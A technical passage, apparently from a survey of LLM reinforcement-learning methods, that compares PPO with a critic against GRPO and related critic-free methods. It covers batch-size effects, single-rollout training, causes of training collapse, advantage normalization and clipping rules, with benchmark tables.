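The plain policy gradient in that comparison, as Ahmadian and colleagues define it, still subtracts a learned baseline at each token, and they train this baseline in the same way as a critic. The result is strong evidence against bootstrapping, but only RLOO's results are evidence against having a critic at all. A default PPO run, with $\lambda = 0.95$, bootstraps heavily on long answers and is therefore easy to beat, unlike the runs at $\lambda = 1$ with which Xu and colleagues outperformed DPO.

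DeepSeek dropped the critic for more practical reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 144,000 maths questions, with 64 answers per question and batches of 1,024. The rewards came from a learned reward model.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
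| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Training made only one policy update per batch, so the probability ratios stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. The scores show that GRPO can improve a model without a critic, but they don't show that it works better than PPO.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made GRPO famous. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning, using programs that checked the answers and their format. It then trained the full R1 model by alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, it added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), so DeepSeek used GRPO to train a major model on preferences as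 well as on maths. Wei and colleagues write that open projects have largely abandoned critics since R1 to save memory, simplify their software and avoid unreliable predictions.

### How batch size changes the comparison

Wei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because each had tested a single batch size. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, varying the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and task difficulty.

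Their explanation starts from the direction of an update, since common optimizers largely ignore its length. An estimate can point the wrong way for two reasons. Errors in the critic can turn the average update away from the true gradient, and random variation between answers can turn any single update away from the average. They measure the first with the alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between the average update and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. They measure the second with the noise scale $\nu$, the variance of the estimate from one answer divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

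$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$. If PPO has less noise and GRPO has better alignment, PPO can be better at small batch sizes and GRPO at large ones. The two are equal at

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - q\, \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{q - 1}, \qquad q = \left(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\right)^2$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. Then $B^*$ is about 2,170. With 128 answers, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 8,192 answers, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO.

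Less bootstrapping brings PPO's alignment closer to GRPO's, which moves the crossover to larger batches. Longer tasks may also move the crossover. When the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the variance of a basic policy-gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of actions.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot run, where they could measure the true gradient almost exactly. The formula's median error was 0.015 for the pole and 0.003 for the robot. As the number of actions rose from 5 to 200, GRPO's noise scale for the robot rose from 144 to 4,032. Over the same range, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in training on the pole task rose from 4 to 65,536.

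They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks. In a terminal task, the model runs commands on a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests check the result. The table gives average benchmark scores. PPO's $\alpha$ sets $\lambda$ from the answer's length, and a higher $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping. At the first token of a long answer, the observed outcome has almost no weight when $\alpha$ is 0.1, a weight of 14% when it is 0.5 and a weight of 51% when it is 1.5.

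| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
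| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In maths, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points with a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points with a batch size of 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and tied with the other two versions of PPO. In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at a batch size of 2,048.

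The maths results come from three training runs per setting, but the terminal results come from only one. Wei and colleagues evaluated each terminal model eight times, which captures variation between evaluations but not between training runs. PPO led in all four terminal comparisons at the smaller sizes, so its lead probably isn't due to chance, but a second set of runs could change the margin considerably.

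GRPO needed groups of 16 answers per terminal task, so a batch of 128 answers covered eight tasks. PPO could use one answer per task because the critic supplied the baseline, so the same batch size covered 128 tasks. The critic also received information that a preference run can't provide, namely the correct answer and a solution in maths, and the hidden tests in terminal tasks. Removing this information in maths changed the benchmark average by no more than 0.3 points, but the researchers did not repeat the check on terminal tasks.

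The cost difference follows the same pattern as the scores. In terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using an estimated 91 H100 GPU-hours instead of 342. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that is about $250 instead of $940. These figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. If all of it were added to one run, PPO would still use less than half of GRPO's compute. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

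A critic looks most useful when each rollout takes so much compute that a team can generate only a few hundred per update, as is often the case with long agent tasks. For short maths answers, the batches of 1,024 that DeepSeek used are large enough for GRPO to match PPO.

### Training on one answer per prompt

Long agent tasks create another problem for GRPO, because it can't compute the advantages for a group of answers until the slowest one is finished. In asynchronous training, the model keeps being updated in the meantime, so the answers that finished early come from an outdated version of it.

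In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the wait by sampling one answer per prompt and bringing back the critic. Their method, SAO, updates the critic twice for each policy update so that its predictions keep up with the policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable. When an agent uses tools, the model doesn't write the tools' output, so SAO leaves that output out of the advantage calculation by comparing the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next.

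They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve maths problems with Python and, separately, to fix real software bugs from GitHub. The table gives the share of problems solved on three maths tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of bug fixing.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 55.8% | – |
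| GRPO with SAO's limit on updates | 93.5% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| One answer, average of recent rewards | 79.8% | 55.3% | – | – |

Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from how it limits updates, not from the critic. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores in the table are from before the collapse. SAO ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, whichever direction the update would push it. Adding this rule to GRPO made it stable and closed 16 points of its 20-point gap with SAO on BeyondAIME. The critic is still essential when there is only one answer per prompt. Replacing it with the average of up to eight recent rewards for the same prompt lowered the score by almost 20 points (last row).

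GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the only released model that Hou and colleagues say was trained with SAO. Other teams have begun to adapt SAO. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) uses it for a coding agent because running a group of long software sessions for every task would be expensive. The paper describes this choice as an engineering trade-off, not as evidence that SAO is generally better than GRPO.

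SAO also depends on a critic that its developers pretrained on a large amount of data and have not released. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without that critic and found that SAO beat GRPO on agent tasks but lost to it on single-turn reasoning. It proposes using GRPO's group averages early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, and switching to one answer per prompt later. With this change, the method matched or beat GRPO early on and reached a higher final score.

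Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, tested a critic on larger models, with both groups and single answers. Like Hou and colleagues, they pretrained the critic, but they focused on the variety of its training data. Only 5% of their starting model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for a version from later in training. A critic trained only on the starting model's answers could learn that long answers fail, so they pretrained it on answers from models of different strengths. This requires a team to already have stronger versions of the model to sample from.

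The table compares S3AC's average benchmark scores with those of the best critic-free method in the same setting. With groups of samples, that method was GRPO-X, a GRPO variant with several recent improvements.

| Model | Answers per prompt | Best critic-free method | S3AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
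| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 70.4 | 80.9 |

Part of S3AC's lead over GRPO-X at 35 billion parameters comes from using the critic's predictions to choose prompts of medium difficulty before generating any answers. Without this selection, S3AC scored 79.0 and its lead fell from 4.1 points to 2.6. The 397-billion-parameter run did not use selection, so its 2.2-point lead is more direct evidence for the critic's advantages. Each S3AC step took 27% to 40% longer than a GRPO-X step. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

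With one answer per prompt, the two critic-free methods improved at first on the 35-billion-parameter model and then declined, while S3AC kept most of its gains through 1,600 updates. Rewards were 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one. The critic-free methods used the batch's average reward as the baseline, so they penalized a failure equally on every prompt. If a critic instead predicts -0.9 for a very hard problem and 0.8 for an easy one, a failure gets an advantage of about -0.1 on the hard problem and -1.8 on the easy one.

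Groups can still help when there is a critic. When both runs used prompt selection and batches of 4,096 answers, S3AC scored 76.9 with single answers and 80.5 with groups. However, the group runs also discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong and generated more to replace them, which may explain part of the difference. Single answers look as good as groups in the table, but at 35 billion parameters the single-answer run used batches of 8,192 answers, while the group run used 4,096.

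These studies all train a critic, but they change PPO's ordinary clipping. Wei and colleagues and Hou and colleagues drop tokens with extreme ratios. Shen and colleagues cap the ratio but let the token keep contributing to the update, and they also mask extreme cases. When Hou and colleagues tried VAPO, an earlier recipe with a critic and PPO-style clipping, it collapsed after about 90 steps. The results support training a critic, but a team that runs PPO as published in 2017 can't expect the same gains.

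### Evidence from learned preferences

Nearly all the results in favour of the critic come from maths, science, code and terminal tasks with checkable rewards. Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to ordinary preference training. They ran only one experiment close to it, in which an AI judge rewarded one writing style and then, partway through training, a different one. SAO adapted faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards, but they did not compare it with GRPO.

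A critic may help less when training on preferences. Chat answers are usually much shorter than agent sessions, so on Wei and colleagues' account, GRPO should catch up with PPO at a smaller batch size. A reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, so few groups are wasted. Ahmadian and colleagues, who did use learned preferences, also got better results with RLOO than with PPO. But Zhu and colleagues' customer-service runs ended far below the starting model with both PPO and GRPO, so removing the critic does not protect a run from a faulty reward model.

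*PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) reduces the time and memory needed for critic-free preference training. Despite its name, the method uses group averages in place of PPO's critic, though it keeps the clipped objective. It generates and scores complete answers, then trains on each one only up to a randomly chosen cutoff, which saves both time and memory compared with training on every token.

Skipping later tokens would normally bias training towards the openings of answers. PS-PPO corrects for this by dividing each token's contribution by the probability of keeping it. For example, if a token 800 places into an answer has a 25% chance of being kept, its contribution is multiplied by four when it is kept, so the expected update stays the same. This weighting also increases the variance of the updates. In maths, keeping 128 tokens on average gave a mean accuracy of 37.9%, while keeping 64 gave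 34.0%.

The approach relies on the early text of an answer often determining the outcome. Hwang and Kim took correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, cut them off at the 75% mark and sampled new endings. In 93% of cases, at least four in five of the new endings also led to a correct answer.

They also tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B to be a helpful assistant, using HH-RLHF prompts and a learned reward model. The strongest competing method was DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces groups whose rewards are all equal.

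| Method | Average reward-model score |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 4.71 |
| RLOO | 5.94 |
| GRPO | 6.36 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6.82 |
| PS-PPO | 7.00 |
| DAPO | 7.12 |

In Hwang and Kim's experiments, PS-PPO scored slightly lower than DAPO but trained in 4.4 hours instead of 11.3, with peak memory of 45.7 GB instead of 77.9 GB. The scores come from the same reward model that supplied the training signal, so they don't show that people would prefer the answers. The experiments did not include a method with a critic.

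Dr. GRPO beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons, which is consistent with the concern about dividing by the standard deviation of learned scores. But the gap between Dr. GRPO and RLOO is larger, at 0.88 points, even though their advantages differ by only 14% with eight answers per prompt, so other differences between the two implementations must explain most of it. A team comparing a critic with groups of samples should therefore change only the source of the advantages and keep the loss, clipping, KL penalty and treatment of length the same.

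## Keeping a PPO run stable

A PPO run can improve for hundreds of updates and then collapse, and the model's answers then stay bad however long training continues. Some collapses begin in the critic, others in the policy update or in the software that connects the models. These causes need different fixes, and with several of them the reward curve looks normal at first.

### What the early recipes found

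In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a plain version of PPO and tracked how the training failed. The training loss settled smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the higher-scoring answers better. The policy had fallen into a fixed pattern of answering that the reward model scored too highly.

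Three other measurements did reveal the problem: the KL divergence from the supervised model, the average answer length, and the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A value of 4 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly between four tokens. The collapsed policy wrote longer answers with lower perplexity.

Zheng and colleagues then tested fixes separately. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference. Normalizing the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training steady for a while, but the same drift continued more slowly. Only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for entropy gave lasting stability. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They preferred the KL penalty because the entropy bonus worked only with carefully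 chosen settings.

The final recipe from Zheng and colleagues, PPO-max, combines normalized and clipped rewards, a KL penalty, a critic trained before the policy, limits on gradient size, and some pretraining data. They say they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance, and PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts about harmful topics, human judges preferred its answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

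Huang and colleagues showed how much a PPO run can depend on its random seed. They trained summarizers of three sizes with four seeds each and the same learning rate throughout. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries in nearly 80% of comparisons judged by GPT. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and their summaries won less than 20% of comparisons. Both policies had learned to run words together without spaces. PPO had still optimized its objective successfully, since these two runs earned a higher total reward than the healthy runs, even after the KL penalty.

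A reward model learns to score an answer only at its end-of-text marker, so its score for an answer without one is meaningless. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed reward of -1. They also warn against using this marker as padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. Training software ignores padding, so the supervised model would never learn to end its answers.

### A critic that starts out wrong

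In the chat experiments by Zheng and colleagues, runs converged to similar results whether the critic was initialized from the reward model or the supervised model. Training the critic in advance mainly smoothed the early updates. With long reasoning answers, however, a poor choice of initialization can make the run fail.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one. They used two common defaults, $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic copied from a reward model. The model's answers quickly became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

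The copied critic caused this because a reward model gives low scores to text that looks incomplete. The critic's predictions therefore rise as an answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is good, and PPO credits each rise to the latest token. Suppose the predictions rise by 0.01 per token and reach 0 just before the last token, and the answer is wrong. The last token gets an advantage of -1. A token 100 places earlier gains about 0.20 from the spurious rises and loses only 0.006 for the wrong answer, so its advantage is about 0.19. PPO therefore reinforces tokens early in an answer and discourages those near the end, so the policy learns to write short answers.

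A plot of the average advantage against token position shows this bias before the answers get much shorter. The remedy is to freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on their rewards. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, 100 steps of this pretraining worked best. After 100 steps of PPO, the policy then solved 30.1% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 20.6% when the critic had 50 steps of pretraining and 25.1% when it had 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining made the critic overfit.

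Shorter warm-ups are common in later work. Qi, Zhou and Lee used 15 steps in their larger experiments. They saw no benefit from any warm-up in their small experiment, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on problems it could already solve.

### A final reward that fades over long answers

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward's weight 100 tokens before the end is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. This weakens the policy's advantages and harms the critic's training, because the critic's target for that token consists almost entirely of its own earlier predictions, so its mistakes persist.

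Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so the critic learns directly from the final reward, but allow a lower value for the policy's advantages. They argue that noise harms the critic less than the policy because the critic learns by regression, which averages noisy targets. Their method, VC-PPO, combines separate $\lambda$ values with critic pretraining. The table gives the share of AIME problems solved on a single attempt, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

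| Method | λ for the policy | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, compares plain PPO at this length with VC-PPO at twice the length. At the longer length, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, which turns off bootstrapping, lowered the score by more than 12 points here, but Ahmadian and colleagues had found that setting best for chat. Their critic was not pretrained separately, and chat answers contain less randomness for a critic to remove. A $\lambda$ below 1 is therefore worth trying only once the critic is accurate.

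*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built on this recipe with the same base model. It also introduced the length-dependent $\lambda$ that Wei and colleagues later used, and set $\alpha$ to 0.05. With this value, later predictions count over a distance of about 5% of the answer, whatever the answer's length. That is 50 tokens in an answer of 1,000, and 500 in one of 10,000. The final reward still has almost no weight at the start of an answer, so the opening depends on the critic, which is why the critic has to learn from the final reward.

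To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| VAPO without an extra imitation loss on correct answers | 54 |
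| VAPO with one answer per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The separate losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between plain PPO and VAPO. The failures therefore overlap, and a team that fixes one may see little improvement until it fixes another. DAPO, the strongest critic-free method in the comparison, scored 50.

Three repeated VAPO runs all peaked at 60 or 61, and none crashed. VAPO was less reliable on other tasks. It collapsed in the agent experiments by Hou and colleagues, and a version without the imitation loss did badly in later coding experiments.

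Even a carefully trained critic may remain inaccurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adopted VC-PPO's two fixes and found them insufficient. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on maths problems. They compared these predictions with reliable estimates, made by sampling several endings for each partial answer and averaging the rewards. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and at every size the error varied sharply across ten random seeds.

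Shan and colleagues suggest that a critic needs more computation than one pass through a network allows. Their alternative critic writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. It performed better in long maths runs than an ordinary critic or critic-free training, but it has to generate text for every prediction. For a team with an ordinary critic, the same experiment supports using a small one, since a large critic took more memory and was barely more accurate.

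### Answers that reach the length limit

Every run has a maximum answer length. The reward for an answer cut off at the limit is a poor measure of the reasoning up to that point, so many teams leave such answers out of training. In GRPO this filtering affects only the policy, but in PPO a team also has to decide whether to train the critic on the cut-off answers. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving them out of the critic's training can ruin a run.

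A critic that sees only finished answers learns the average reward of finished answers. The policy then makes a finished answer more likely only if it beats that average. A mediocre finished answer becomes less likely, even though it is better than an unfinished one, and unfinished answers never enter the comparison. Write $C$ for the event that the answer finishes. If the critic is accurate, the average update for a given prompt is

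$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C])\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, C\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

The right-hand side comes from writing $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$ as the total reward of finished answers divided by the probability of finishing, then differentiating that quotient. A policy can raise this ratio by finishing less often. Suppose cut-off answers earn 0, and the policy finishes 90% of its answers with an average reward of 0.5. If it moves to finishing 30% with an average of 0.8, the objective $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the average reward over all answers falls from 0.45 to 0.24.

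Subtracting a baseline normally leaves the expected update unchanged, but this assumes that the update uses every sampled answer. Filtering removes answers after their outcome is known, so the baseline affects the direction of training.

Zhou and colleagues observed this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on open-ended programming problems with graded scores. When they filtered for both policy and critic, the reward of finished answers improved while the share of cut-off answers approached 100%. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's updates worked best. With this method, the critic in the example above predicts 0.45, so finished answers have an average advantage of 0.05 and finishing becomes more likely. If only 30% of answers finished, that average would be 0.56, a much stronger push.

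A reward curve that covers only finished answers can rise throughout the failure, so anyone judging a run should ask for the average reward over all answers and the share of answers that reach the length limit.

### Prompts with noisy rewards

Filtering only the policy's updates left one problem in the programming runs, a sudden drop in reward near step 160. Zhou and colleagues trace such drops to prompts whose rewards vary widely. At a given point in an answer, the average squared size of the critic's gradient is proportional to

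$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)$$

The first term is the critic's error, which shrinks as the critic learns. The second is the randomness of the reward, which remains. Suppose the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 and those for another 0.3. Even once the critic predicts both averages correctly, the second prompt's squared gradients are nine times as large as the first's, and they are entirely noise.

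EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled rewards, with a minimum divisor so that prompts with identical rewards don't dominate. In the example, this makes the two gradients the same size. This weighting doesn't change the critic's correct prediction for any prompt, which is still the prompt's average reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is riskier because it changes which prompts the policy improves on.

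EasyPPO also trains the critic on four smaller mini-batches instead of one batch of 512 answers. Most training software shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set size, so if one extreme answer makes the gradient ten times too large, the contributions of the other 511 answers also shrink tenfold. In a mini-batch of 128, this affects only 127 others. But smaller batches average out less noise. Without the weighting, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse, so adopting the smaller batches alone is risky.

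The table gives each method's best validation score during training. Search-R1 trains a model to answer questions with a search engine.

| Method | FrontierCS (coding) | AIME 2024 (maths) | Search-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering the policy's updates only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |
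| EasyPPO's relative gain over PPO | 14.89% | 2.28% | 9.47% |

These gains come from one run per method and task. The maths gain of 1.46 points is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam. The gains also compare each method's best score, which hides the later collapses that motivated the work. EasyPPO was the only method that stayed stable on all three tasks.

The researchers repeated the coding comparison with three different starting critics. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs with filtering alone did. If both methods were equally prone to collapse, two failures among the six runs would both fall on the filtering runs one time in five. The result is encouraging, but a team would need more runs to estimate how often EasyPPO fails.

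Two settings help isolate the critic as the cause of the collapses. All the PPO and EasyPPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so bootstrapping cannot explain them. The runs also made only one policy update per batch of answers, so the probability ratios could not drift and clipping had almost no effect.

### Best Practice Critic Optimization, step by step

Qi, Zhou and Lee tested for instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems, chose because it could already solve them. A sound method should therefore bring the reward close to 100%. If the reward stays well below that, the fault lies in the optimization and not in the model or the data. A team can run the same check on its own software before paying for a full run.

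They started with ordinary PPO at $\lambda = 1$ and changed one component at a time, keeping each earlier change unless noted.

1. **A different clipping rule.** Limiting the absolute change in each token's probability stopped PPO's collapse at $\lambda = 1$, but training became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$. The researchers kept 0.99 for the next steps as a stress test, because it lets the critic's errors into the advantages.
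2. **Bounded values.** Rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic often predicted values outside that range. The new critic converts its raw output $z$ into $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z$, which always lies between 0 and 1. A raw output of 10 becomes 0.97. This made training stable at $\lambda = 0.99$.
3. **Observed rewards as targets.** As in VC-PPO, the critic learned from the final reward alone. The reward became steadier and rose faster.
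4. **No advantage normalization.** Using the raw advantages left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data.
5. **Extra information for the critic.** The critic saw the correct answer to each problem, but the policy did not. The policy learned faster, then began to overfit sooner.
6. **Length-adaptive $\lambda$.** For this test the researchers took the extra information away again. A fixed value of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but lost accuracy on AIME later. With $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the final reward about 8% of the weight at the first token, training was faster than at $\lambda = 1$ and overfitted less than at 0.99.

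The third step also showed that explained variance can mislead. This statistic is the share of the variation in the critic's targets that its predictions account for, and 1 is a perfect fit. With bootstrapped targets, it quickly approached 1 while the policy's training was still unstable. Those targets consist largely of the critic's own old predictions, which are easy to match. Explained variance is informative only when measured against the rewards that answers actually earned. Even then it can mislead, as in the EasyPPO experiments, where one rival method's explained variance came close to 1 only after its policy had collapsed.

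The extra information in the fifth step can't leak into the deployed model, because developers discard the critic after training. This information improved both learning speed and AIME accuracy on a larger set of 40,300 problems, where overfitting was less of a danger. Official solutions also helped a little, though they existed for only 7,300 of the problems.

On that larger set, the full recipe beat a strong critic-based baseline and Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. Every method used the same number of answers per step. The recipe also beat both on one 30-billion-parameter model, but on another it beat only the critic-based baseline and roughly tied with Dr. GRPO.

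The test most relevant to alignment used open-ended prompts. A frozen 4-billion-parameter judge scored each answer against a written rubric for that prompt, and a model of the same size learned from the scores. The model learned faster with the recipe than with either baseline, though Dr. GRPO eventually reached a similar reward. Showing the rubric to the critic raised the critic's explained variance but did not improve the policy. The reward curves show the judge's scores, so they are evidence of stable optimization but little evidence of whether people would like the answers.

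A PPO run that uses a preference reward model can't copy the recipe exactly, because bounding the critic requires a known range of rewards and a Bradley-Terry reward model has none. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward, as InstructGPT did, shifts the range further. A team could map the reward model's scores into a fixed interval and move the penalty into the loss, but Qi, Zhou and Lee did not test that.

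### Whether to normalize advantages

The fourth step contradicts the common practice of normalizing advantages. Huang and colleagues list advantage normalization among the standard details of PPO, and Xu and colleagues found that it fixed their failing runs on code. Qi, Zhou and Lee, however, call it fundamentally problematic.

One objection to normalizing advantages is that updates should shrink as the policy approaches its best performance. Suppose 99% of answers are correct and the critic predicts 0.99. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.01 and a wrong one -0.99, and the standard deviation is about 0.1. Normalization multiplies both advantages by about ten, so small errors in the critic cause large updates to a policy that hardly needs to change. Subtracting the batch average can also reverse an advantage's sign. If the average advantage is 0.1, a token with an advantage of 0.05 becomes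 slightly less likely when it should become more likely.

The two studies used almost opposite settings. Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a program that passed, and their models failed most problems. If 20% of programs pass, the standard deviation is 4, so normalization makes the advantages four times smaller. It therefore shrank their updates but enlarged those in the near-perfect runs of Qi, Zhou and Lee. Xu and colleagues also used ordinary clipping and added normalization when their batches held only 64 answers, while Qi, Zhou and Lee used the new clipping rule and 1,024 answers per step. The scaling explanation fits both results, but confirming it would take an experiment that changes only the scale of the reward.

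On the larger maths dataset, where the model was still far from perfect, removing normalization brought only a modest gain. A team with rewards between 0 and 1 can reasonably leave normalization out. If the reward scale is large or arbitrary, dividing every reward by one fixed constant stabilizes training without enlarging the updates late in the run.

### Clipping and rare tokens

PPO's clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a rare token can gain far less probability than a common one. With a limit of 0.2, a token at probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96, an increase 800 times as large.

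This makes it hard for the policy to learn from an unusual token that led to a good answer, but it can still quickly reinforce tokens that were already likely. Entropy can then collapse, meaning that the policy writes nearly the same answer every time and training has no alternatives to compare.

*VAPO* borrows a fix from DAPO: it raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Loosening the lower limit too would let the policy push the probability of rare tokens to zero, which also reduces variety. Removing this change lowered VAPO's score by 14 points. Even with the higher limit, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.00128 in one round.

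Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which Qi, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, changes what the limit measures. In the version that Qi, Zhou and Lee use, a token's gradient disappears when its probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a fixed amount:

$$|\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)| > \epsilon$$

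If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the rare token can rise from 0.001 to 0.101 and the common one from 0.8 to 0.9. The rule is also less sensitive to numerical error. A discrepancy of 0.0005 in the rare token's probability changes its ratio by 50%, which is enough to trigger ordinary clipping but far below the limit of 0.1 on the change in probability.

The clearest evidence for DPPO is the first step of the easy maths test, where it alone prevented a collapse. It does not replace a good critic, since training became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$. Like ordinary clipping, it checks only the sampled token.

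### When generation and training software disagree

The generation and training programs can give the same token different probabilities, so the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one used in the training calculations. The difference grows when the generation program stores numbers in 8 bits to run faster.

A common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by

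$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid s_t)},\; 2\right)$$

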